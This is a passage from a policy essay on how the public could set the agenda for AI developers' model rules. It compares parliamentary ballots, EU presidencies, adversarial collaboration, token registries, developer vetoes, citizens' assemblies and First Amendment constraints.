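The UK House of Commons draws 20 members by lot at the start of each session to propose bills of their own. Members don't have to name a subject when they enter, according to the Hansard Society (2022), so the draw selects the proposers before their subjects are known. This invites lobbying, because campaigners know which 20 people to approach. Members introduced 2,516 bills of their own between 2010 and 2024, and the Institute for Government found that ballot winners introduced three quarters of those that passed.

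The assisted dying bill for England and Wales shows how much can depend on the draw. A member who had won the ballot introduced the first bill, and the elected House of Commons passed it by 23 votes in 2025. It ran out of time in the House of Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments (Macdonald, 2026, *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament*). In May 2026 Lauren Edwards came second in the next ballot (Labour International, 2026, *Five Labour MPs have Private Members Bill opportunity*) and revived the proposal. In September the Commons rejected the almost identical bill by 286 votes to 270 (Pylas, 2026, *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying*). If none of the 20 winners had taken it up, it would probably have waited at least another session. The Institute for Government's *The public must be properly engaged before assisted dying legislation returns*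 (2026) argues that such a question deserves more than this system can offer.

### Six months in the chair

The Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states meet, is a test case for rotation in a fixed order. A different state takes the presidency every six months. It chairs most of the meetings, decides how much time each subject gets and drafts compromise texts. Each state waits more than 13 years for its next turn.

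The chair clearly affects which subjects advance. In 2007 the political scientist Andreas Warntjen compared presidencies between 1984 and 2001 and found that the Council passed more environmental laws when the state in the chair cared more about the environment. In a 2017 study, Frank Häge measured how much meeting time the Council's working groups gave each policy area over about twenty years, and found that presidencies substantially shifted attention between areas.

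It is harder to establish whether the chair also changes the content of laws. Jelle Schalk and colleagues (2007) and Robert Thomson (2008) used interviews in which experts placed every state's position, and the final outcome, on a scale for each disputed point in several dozen proposals. Outcomes tended to be closer to the position of the state that held the chair when the Council decided. The order of presidencies is settled years ahead, so states can't take the chair just when a favourite law comes up. But a presidency can speed up the laws that are going its way and leave the others to its successor, which would produce the same pattern. The size of any real advantage is therefore uncertain.

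A presidency can also delay a decision, though not for long. In 1999 Germany, which has a large car industry, used its turn to postpone a vote on making manufacturers pay for recycling old cars. Finland took over in July, and the Council agreed on a text that month. A permanent chair could have delayed it for years. Similarly, a topic that a developer wanted to avoid would come up once a less friendly curator took over.

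### Two curators on one menu

With rotation, the public has to wait for a better curator, but an opposing curator can correct the menu immediately. On the earlier caution scale, with the median voter at 5 and the current rule at 9, an organiser who controls the ballot can win with 1.5. If a rival curator can add an option, 8 beats 1.5 because it is slightly closer to 5. If the first curator offers 3 instead, 6.5 beats it. No added option can beat 5, so two curators with opposite aims can both end up proposing moderate options.

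This works only if neither curator has the last word. A curator who sees the other's final offer of 1.5 can win with 8, which is not a moderate option. Both should submit at the same time, or keep revising until neither wants to change anything. They must also be real rivals. Two curators from competing AI companies might disagree about caution but both be happy to leave out a question about advertising.

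The rules of the UK House of Commons reserve 20 days in each session for opposition parties, 17 for the largest and three for the second largest. On its days, each party chooses the subject and writes the motion. On one such day in 2009, the Liberal Democrats proposed that all Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who had served in the British army, should have an equal right to settle in the country. The government lost by 267 votes to 246 and, although such votes do not bind it, changed its policy within a month.

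But the government still picks the dates, and in the session that began in 2017 opposition parties accused it of withholding dates. It also told its members to abstain on some of the motions, which then passed without a vote. After complaints, it promised that a minister would respond within 12 weeks to any motion that passed.

Amendments can also take control away from the party that chose the subject. In February 2024 the Scottish National Party used one of its allotted debate days to call for a ceasefire in Gaza. The Speaker broke with usual practice by allowing Labour, another opposition party, to propose its own wording. The House approved Labour's text, and members never voted on the original. Anyone who reserves an option for a critic should therefore also guarantee that the critic's wording reaches the voters.

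### Questions written by people who disagree

Scientists sometimes settle disputes by designing a study with their opponents, a practice the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called adversarial collaboration. It provides useful evidence about opposing curators because many of the disputes turn out to depend on wording.

Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people work better towards goals they have helped to set. Latham had found that it made little difference, while Erez had found that it mattered a lot. With Edwin Locke as mediator, they ran joint experiments, published in 1988, and traced much of the disagreement to their instructions. Latham gave people a reason for the goals he assigned, whereas Erez only told them what to do. Neither had treated this difference as important when working alone.

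In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising once income passed about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and published the result in 2023. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions, and most people gave the happy answer, so there was no way to tell contented people from very happy ones. Happiness levelled off only among the least happy fifth. A menu with too few options can hide a difference in the same way.

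Opponents can also write questions together regularly. In the United States, NBC News has for decades commissioned polls from a Democratic firm and a Republican firm working together. Each firm has a professional reason to object to a question that favours the other party, but neither has much reason to ask about a subject that embarrasses both parties.

The nearest example in AI concerned forecasts. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 11 people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and 11 sceptics to look for questions whose answers would change both sides' minds. They found some, though the worried group's median estimate of the risk by 2100 still ended at about 20% and the sceptics' at about 0.1%. Finding such questions is enough for writing a menu, because rivals need to agree only on what to ask. But it took well-informed people weeks, so a developer could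 do this for a few important questions each year but not for hundreds of statements.

### Lists that anyone can challenge

Some cryptocurrency projects have tried to do without appointed curators. Mike Goldin, of the blockchain company ConsenSys, described the best-known design, the token-curated registry, in 2017. To add a site to a list of trustworthy websites, for example, someone deposits $100 worth of the project's tokens. If nobody objects within a week, the site goes on the list. Anyone who objects must match the deposit, and the token holders then vote, with one vote per token. The winner and the voters on the winning side share the loser's deposit.

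Like any deposit, this one deters both spammers and people with little money. It also saves work, because only disputed entries need review. But a challenger risks $100 to gain $50, half of the loser's deposit, and should object only if the chance of winning is above two thirds, so doubtful entries will often get through. People will also hesitate to submit anything unusual, since unpopular entries are the most likely to lose their deposits.

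The vote is the weakest part. If the holders of only 10% of the tokens vote, a newcomer can outvote them by buying slightly more than 10%. Voters also earn money for being on the winning side, so they have a reason to guess how others will vote instead of judging the entry. Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas analysed token-weighted voting in 2020 and concluded that it generally discourages honest votes and that many platforms would do better to give everyone an equal vote.

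Evidence from practice isn't encouraging either. adChain, an early registry of websites for advertisers, launched in 2018 but never came into wide use. In 2022 the analysis firm Chainalysis found that in several large organisations that make decisions with tokens, fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. In March 2025 the betting site Polymarket used a similar system of deposits and challenges to settle a bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States. The token holders ruled that it had, although there was no signed agreement, and press reports attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder.

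An AI developer could easily afford to outvote everyone else on such a list. The challenge procedure is still worth copying without the money. Each participant could have two challenges a year, and a small jury drawn by lot could decide disputes. Moderators would then spend time only on disputed entries.

### Continuity, contradictions and vetoes

A new curator can drop whatever the previous one left unfinished. The EU reduces this problem by having three successive presidencies agree on an 18-month programme, and East Belgium's citizens' council renews only part of its membership at a time. But overlap weakens the main benefit of rotation, because a departing curator can influence the next one. Some subjects will also go unraised for a long time. If each curator serves three months and one in five would raise a given subject, there is a 17% chance that nobody raises it within two years.

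People voting on successive menus can also adopt contradictory rules. If they adopt "answer every lawful request" from one curator's ballot and "refuse questions about medication doses" from the next, nobody has asked them to choose between the two. Each new option should therefore name the existing rules it would replace, so that people vote on which to keep.

Opposing curators might strike out too many options. American employers and unions often choose an arbitrator by taking turns to delete names from a list until one remains. This works because they need only one name. Suppose two curators did the same with five options at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 on the caution scale. The permissive curator would delete 9 and then 7, and the cautious one would delete 1 and then 3, leaving voters only the option at 5. That is a reasonable compromise, but the curators would have made the choice instead of the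 voters.

Amendments can also act as a veto, as they did for the assisted dying bill. A small group in the Lords could stop it without defeating it, by keeping the debate going until the session ended. By the time the Commons voted again, the majority had changed. A developer's process needs a fixed date when the ballot will go ahead with whatever options are ready. Curators who disapprove of an option could attach a short objection but should not be able to remove it or delay the vote.

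### Choosing the curators

In parliaments, elections determine who is in the opposition. A developer has no elections, so it could pick mild critics as opposing curators, just as it could for a stakeholder panel. A lottery among organisations that apply would prevent this, but anyone could improve their chances by setting up several organisations.

Participants in each public vote could instead choose the curators for the next one. Suppose 60% approve of both organisation A and the very similar organisation B, while 40% approve only of C. If the two most popular organisations became curators, A and B would write all the options. To avoid this, the organisers could give the first place to the most popular organisation and the second to the one with the most support among participants who did not approve of the first. C would then get the second place. Large organisations would still have an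 advantage because more people know them, and views that no organisation supports would have no curator. A committee chosen by lot is better at noticing such views, so it could pick the topics and leave the curators to write the options.

For each topic, the two curators could write two options each, and the developer could write one. With six topics a year, participants would have only 30 options to read. The curators could be replaced at different times, so that one of them always knew about the unfinished work.

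The method of counting votes would matter, because a curator who can add options can try to split the other side's support. Suppose 55% of voters want a cautious rule and 45% a permissive one. The permissive curator could use a spare place to add a second, slightly reworded cautious option. If the cautious voters divided 30 to 25 between the two versions, the permissive option would win on first choices with 45%. Asking people to rank the options and comparing each pair would prevent this, because either cautious version would beat the permissive one by 55 to 45.

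## Does an open agenda matter if the developer can veto the result?

Petitioners, committees and curators can put good options on the ballot, but the developer can refuse to train its model on the winning one. Whether an open agenda still matters depends largely on how satisfied the developer is with its current rule.

### What a veto does to the result

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, an organiser proposes and voters accept or refuse. The roles can be reversed, so that the public proposes and the developer accepts or refuses. On the caution scale, suppose the developer wants 4, the median voter wants 2 and the current rule is 7. If the developer makes the proposal, it proposes 4, and the public accepts because 4 is closer to 2 than 7 is. If the public makes the proposal, it proposes 2 and gets it despite the developer's veto, because the developer will accept anything between 1 and 7, since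 nothing in that range is further from 4 than the current rule.

If the current rule is already 4, the developer rejects every change and open submission gains the public nothing. It helps if a veto has a downside for the developer, which might be having to give reasons in public or losing users' trust. If that downside is as bad for the developer as a one-point move on the scale, it will accept 3. In general, a developer that wants d accepts any proposal within |q − d| + c of d, where q is the current rule and c is the downside of refusing, measured in points on the scale.

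| Current rule | Cost of a veto | Result if the developer proposes | Result if the public proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The third row is probably the usual case for model rules, because the developer wrote the current rule. The exceptions are outdated rules and subjects that have no rule yet. OpenAI lists new capabilities and products among the regular causes of changes to its Model Spec, and gives rules for autonomous agents and for users under 18 as examples. The public will have the most influence if it can make proposals before the company settles on a position.

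Developers can usually rewrite a proposal as well as refuse it, which makes things worse for the public. A developer that can change 2 into 4 gets 4 whatever the current rule is, so the power to rewrite is more useful to it than a veto. Postponing a proposal also keeps the current rule in force, and probably does the developer less harm than refusing because there is no particular day on which people can complain.

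People from many departments approve changes to the Model Spec, which complicates treating the company as one person. If the current rule were 7 and two departments both had to agree to a change, one wanting 3 and the other 5, the second department would refuse anything below 3. The public would get 3, whereas a single developer that wanted 4 would have accepted 2.

However, the model assumes that everyone already knows all the options. In practice, a participant may suggest something that the company never considered and is happy to adopt without pressure. A public rule may have got into one of Anthropic's AI models this way.

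### From advice to control

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale, the Democracy Levels, for how much power an organisation has handed over. They took the idea from the levels of autonomy used for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the public process does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Most model rules |
| 1 | Informs the organisation, which starts the process when it likes, sets its remit and interprets the results | Anthropic's 2023 exercise, Meta's forums |
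| 2 | Produces a complete decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance | |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision, unless it turns out to be infeasible | |
| 4 | Starts automatically when a set condition is met, and is binding | Rulings by Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts |
| 5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | |

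No AI developer appears to have got past level 1 for its model rules. Ovadya and colleagues say that Anthropic's 2023 exercise could have reached level 2 if the company had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword and accept the results, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's 2025 exercise fits level 1 because the company chose the questions and interpreted the responses. Facebook's formal rules for user votes looked like level 4 because enough comments automatically triggered a vote, but the turnout requirement made the votes only advisory in practice.

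A process can reach a high level without being democratic. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts, was never meant to represent the public. Its advice on broader policy is only at level 1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess a process on 13 further dimensions, including whether participants are well informed and whether the process can withstand manipulation. They warn that giving binding power to a weak process can commit an organisation to a bad decision.

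The levels also don't measure who writes the options. A developer could make a binding promise to adopt whichever of its own three options wins, or it could let anyone propose anything and treat the result as advice. Ovadya and colleagues address the problem of developers writing their own options by asking whether the people who propose decisions are representative, but a company could leave this out by quoting only its level.

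### What Anthropic did with the public's rules

One of the 75 public rules influenced models that Anthropic released, as well as the research model. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, Anthropic's report on models announced in March 2024, describes adding a principle "informed by our public input process" that tells Claude to be understanding of, and accessible to, people with disabilities. Anthropic says the change reduced stereotype bias but gives no separate measurement of its effect.

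Anthropic's documents give different dates for when it added the principle. The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* says this began with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. The first document is more likely to be right, since it describes the training of the Claude 3 models themselves. Either way, Anthropic adopted one rule out of 75. About half of the public's ideas were new to the company, so it probably had more than 30 other new ones to choose from. Neither document explains why Anthropic picked this one.

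In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory constitution. It says it asked various outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and will probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. Its announcement mentions no public process. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the law professor Gilad Abiri complains that the new constitution neither refers to the 2023 experiment nor incorporates its lessons. The second claim is hard to establish. Anthropic does ask Claude in the constitution to be even-handed on political questions, and the public's rules also stressed impartiality, but the company may have arrived at this independently.

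The new format makes it harder to repeat the 2023 exercise. In 2023, Anthropic could add a sentence about disability to a list without changing anything else. Adding a public statement to a long argument is harder, and somebody has to decide what the surrounding reasons should be. Participants would probably have to comment on whole passages or on examples of how Claude should respond.

The number of participants doesn't seem to be the obstacle. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, about 80 times as many as took part in 2023. Many said they wanted more time outside work. These answers are useful, but the survey was about people's hopes, not about what Claude should do when those hopes conflict with something else.

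### What OpenAI did with its participants' answers

OpenAI explained its decisions more fully. It sorted the proposals from its 2025 exercise into changes of principle and clarifications, where it had already intended the Spec to say what participants wanted but had worded it unclearly. It cited principle or feasibility as its reasons for the proposals it set aside.

OpenAI also says that it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy of instructions. Hard rules that nobody using the model can override are at the top, and defaults that users can change are below them. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules that people cannot change themselves. Its influence over defaults still matters, because many users never change them.

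The internal reviewers considered product changes already under way, safety policy, the difficulty of inferring a user's intentions, and risks that didn't show up in the data, such as large-scale manipulation. The research team reworked the proposals during these discussions, so the company was using its power to rewrite proposals as well as its power to veto them.

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it had made many changes to the Spec in response to public feedback. It listed feedback forms, public criticism and its efforts to gather democratic input as sources, but did not say how many changes came from each. It also said that the Spec usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what its models do now. A rule proposed by the public that needed a year of research would therefore fit badly into the Spec, even if OpenAI agreed with it.

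Adoption figures alone can't show how much influence the public had, because the developer might have made the same changes anyway. Before asking the public anything, a developer could give an outside organisation a sealed list of the changes it expects to make. The organisation could later compare the list with the changes the developer adopted. Adopted changes that weren't on the list would be better evidence of public influence, though some would still have other causes.

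### Governments that promised to listen

The best-known test of such a promise was in France. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron set up the Citizens' Convention for Climate, made up of 150 people chosen by lot, and asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. He promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, a vote in parliament or direct regulation. In June 2020 they delivered 149 proposals. Macron accepted 146 and refused three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends.

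That is an acceptance rate of 98%, but the government and parliament then weakened many of the proposals. At their last meeting, in early 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken their work into account. The environmental news site Reporterre estimated that year that the government had adopted only about 10% of the proposals. Estimates vary a lot depending on how they count partly adopted proposals, which is a reason to be wary of any single percentage, including one reported by an AI developer.

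The Convention, for example, wanted to ban domestic flights on routes where a lower-carbon journey took less than four hours. The law passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours by train, and only three routes closed. Suppose the government wanted a limit of exactly 2.5 hours. If its only choices had been to accept the proposal or have no ban, it should have accepted four hours, because 4 is closer to 2.5 than 0 is. Its power to rewrite the proposal would then have lowered the limit by an hour and a half.

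A dispute over wording also stopped a referendum. The Convention wanted the French constitution to say that the state "guarantees" the protection of the environment. The National Assembly accepted the verb, but the Senate wanted a weaker one because it worried about the legal consequences. Both houses have to pass an identical text, so the government dropped the plan in July 2021.

Spanish municipalities provide evidence from many smaller decisions. In *Cherry-picking participation* (2018), Joan Font and colleagues examined what happened to 571 proposals from participatory processes. Local authorities were more likely to carry out proposals that were cheap, left existing practices alone and had wide support. The veto model predicts this, because a small departure from current practice is easier to accept. Anthropic's disability principle fits the pattern, since it cost little and conflicted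 with none of the company's other rules, but one case is weak evidence.

Font and colleagues also found that proposals did better when they came from participatory budgeting or from better-run processes, so the design of the process mattered as well as officials' preferences. Participatory budgeting may do better partly because the money is set aside beforehand, and a decision is harder to ignore when everyone knows there is a budget for it.

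### Is participation without power just decoration?

Sherry Arnstein, a policy analyst who had worked on American urban programmes, argued in 1969 that consultation is a "window-dressing ritual" when people have no assurance that anyone will act on their views. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, carried a similar criticism of Claude's constitution by the political scientist Andy Hall. Hall argues that it is not really a constitution, because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and can rewrite it.

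Abiri thinks a thorough document can even do harm, because it makes open questions look settled and people may mistake a company's openness about its decisions for a right to make them. On this view, public exercises add to the problem, because a company can point to its 1,000 participants when anyone asks who authorised its rules. Participants also give up their time, and some will be less willing to take part in a better process later.

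This seems right about legitimacy but too pessimistic about results. Some French travellers now take the train because of a proposal that the government weakened. A public list of rejected proposals is also useful to journalists and legislators, and a rival developer might adopt a proposal from it. A company that wanted the process only for show would have little reason to publish such a list.

Developers also have good arguments for keeping a veto. OpenAI's participants each judged single answers to single prompts, without weighing one principle against another. Someone might reasonably approve of a chatbot writing a persuasive political message for one user but object to it writing a hundred million. Another example OpenAI gives is erotica, which participants judged without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional dependence. A developer may also know about attacks on its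 model that it can't safely describe, and it has to obey the law. If fake accounts have distorted a vote, somebody needs to be able to block the result.

But most of these arguments support something narrower than a general veto. If participants missed a risk, the developer can explain it and ask them to decide again, since how much risk to accept is not a technical question. The case for a veto is strongest when the developer can't share the relevant facts. In that case, an outside reviewer could confirm that those facts exist.

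A reasoned public veto, roughly level 2 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale, is an obvious compromise. The developer would have to adopt the result or publish its reasons for refusing. The European Commission and politicians in East Belgium both have to give reasons, but citizens' proposals to them have so far seldom become policy unchanged. In the model's terms, having to write down reasons may be a penalty of well under one point for an institution.

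Three additions would make a veto harder. Results could take effect automatically after, say, 90 days unless the developer has refused them, so that it can't just postpone a decision. An outside reviewer could send back the developer's reasons for a veto if they don't match the grounds agreed beforehand, as with replies to petitions. The public could also override a veto by a two-thirds majority in a second vote.

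The effect of an override depends on how united voters are. Suppose the current rule is 4 and two thirds of voters want 3 or less. Everyone who wants less than 3.05 prefers a proposal of 2.1 to the current rule, so 2.1 would survive a veto and the public would get almost all it wanted. If reaching two thirds means including voters who want as much as 3.8, the proposal must be above 3.6 to survive. An override would therefore give a clear majority most of what it wants and a divided public very little, which seems about right for a decision that goes against the developer's judgement. It should not apply to refusals based on law or serious danger that a reviewer has confirmed.

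### Ways to bind a developer

All of this assumes that the developer follows the rules of the process. A public promise is the simplest commitment and the easiest to break. Abiri points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising a last resort in 2024, and that the company announced personalised ads in January 2026. People notice broken promises, and American regulators can treat some broken promises to consumers as deception, but a company can decide to accept those consequences.

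A contract with an independent organisation would bind the developer more firmly. The developer could agree to adopt results within a defined remit, or to pay a fixed sum for each veto outside the agreed grounds. The fixed sum would make the cost of such a veto known in advance, whereas damage to reputation can only be guessed. The contract could be limited in time. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might first accept binding decisions for two years. The organisation would need independent funding, because it might hesitate to sue a company that pays its staff.

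In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, the company's limits were contractual, and its constitution for Claude played no part in the dispute.

That case also shows that a binding vote on a constitution might not affect all of a developer's models. Askell and colleagues state that Anthropic's constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. An agreement would therefore have to name the models it covers and require the developer to announce any new exception.

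A company could also change its own structure. Meta set up a trust to fund the Oversight Board so that the company could not cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling. A developer could put the public process in its charter and give an outside trust the power to block changes to it. Directors would then have a legal basis for accepting a result that reduced profits. Shareholders would have to agree first, which is more likely while the company is small or if they already accept a public mission.

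A developer that adopts the winning text still decides what it means in training. One of the public's rules from 2023, "Choose the response that is most acceptable", is too vague to bind anyone. OpenAI also found that when it used a model to apply its Spec, the results depended partly on which model did the interpreting. Participants could reduce the developer's freedom to interpret a rule by voting on a few example answers along with it. An outside evaluator would then test whether new models gave similar answers to the ones people chose. OpenAI already publishes tests for its Spec, but here the public would write them.

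### What American law allows

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what legislators can require of AI developers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression. Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the same principle protects AI companies' choices of training data, alignment objectives and guardrails.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested in the *Moody* case that First Amendment protection may weaken when a company leaves its decisions to machine learning, because it becomes harder to find a human choice behind them. McMullan and Frazier reply in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026) that the human choice behind model rules is unusually clear, since identifiable people write them and the company publishes them under its name. They think a law dictating the political values in such a document would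 probably fail, as the government would have to prove that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, and a law that forced new sentences into a company's rules would look similar.

The same objection would probably apply to a law that made developers adopt whatever a citizens' assembly wrote. Ordinary people would write the text, but the government would force the company to publish it as its own.

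Not everyone thinks the protection extends this far. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech in themselves, because no protected speaker is communicating through them, and that they get only the weaker protection given to tools that help people speak. If courts agreed, they could uphold a law about what models do even if they would strike down a law about what the rules say. McMullan and Frazier also think there is more room to regulate practical provisions, such as warnings that a model is not a lawyer, and they expect national security to count as a compelling interest in some cases.

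They say the government can probably require companies to publish their model rules as a factual disclosure, refuse to buy models whose rules don't meet its specifications, and require models not to help with crimes. It can probably also regulate conduct, for example by requiring AI agents to carry out contracts in good faith, and let companies decide how to achieve this.

A law requiring developers to explain each veto would be harder to defend in court. A company can state neutrally that it rejected a proposal, but its reasons may be matters of opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Requiring developers to publish the proposals, votes and decisions would be legally safer than requiring them to justify the decisions.

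Government purchasing is another way to put pressure on developers. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council backed by federal procurement. A company could refuse to take part and lose only its government sales. But officials would then have some control over the public's agenda, which is worrying because, as McMullan and Frazier argue, a government that can rewrite a model's rules gives its successor the power to rewrite them in the opposite direction.

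Voluntary agreements avoid most of these problems, because the First Amendment restricts the government, not a company's own promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers had named a source after promising confidentiality, and the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect them from being sued for it. A developer that had agreed to adopt the results of a public vote probably could not get out of the agreement by claiming that its rules were speech. A court might still award damages rather than order a company to publish particular words, so the agreement should state how much the developer would owe for breaking it.
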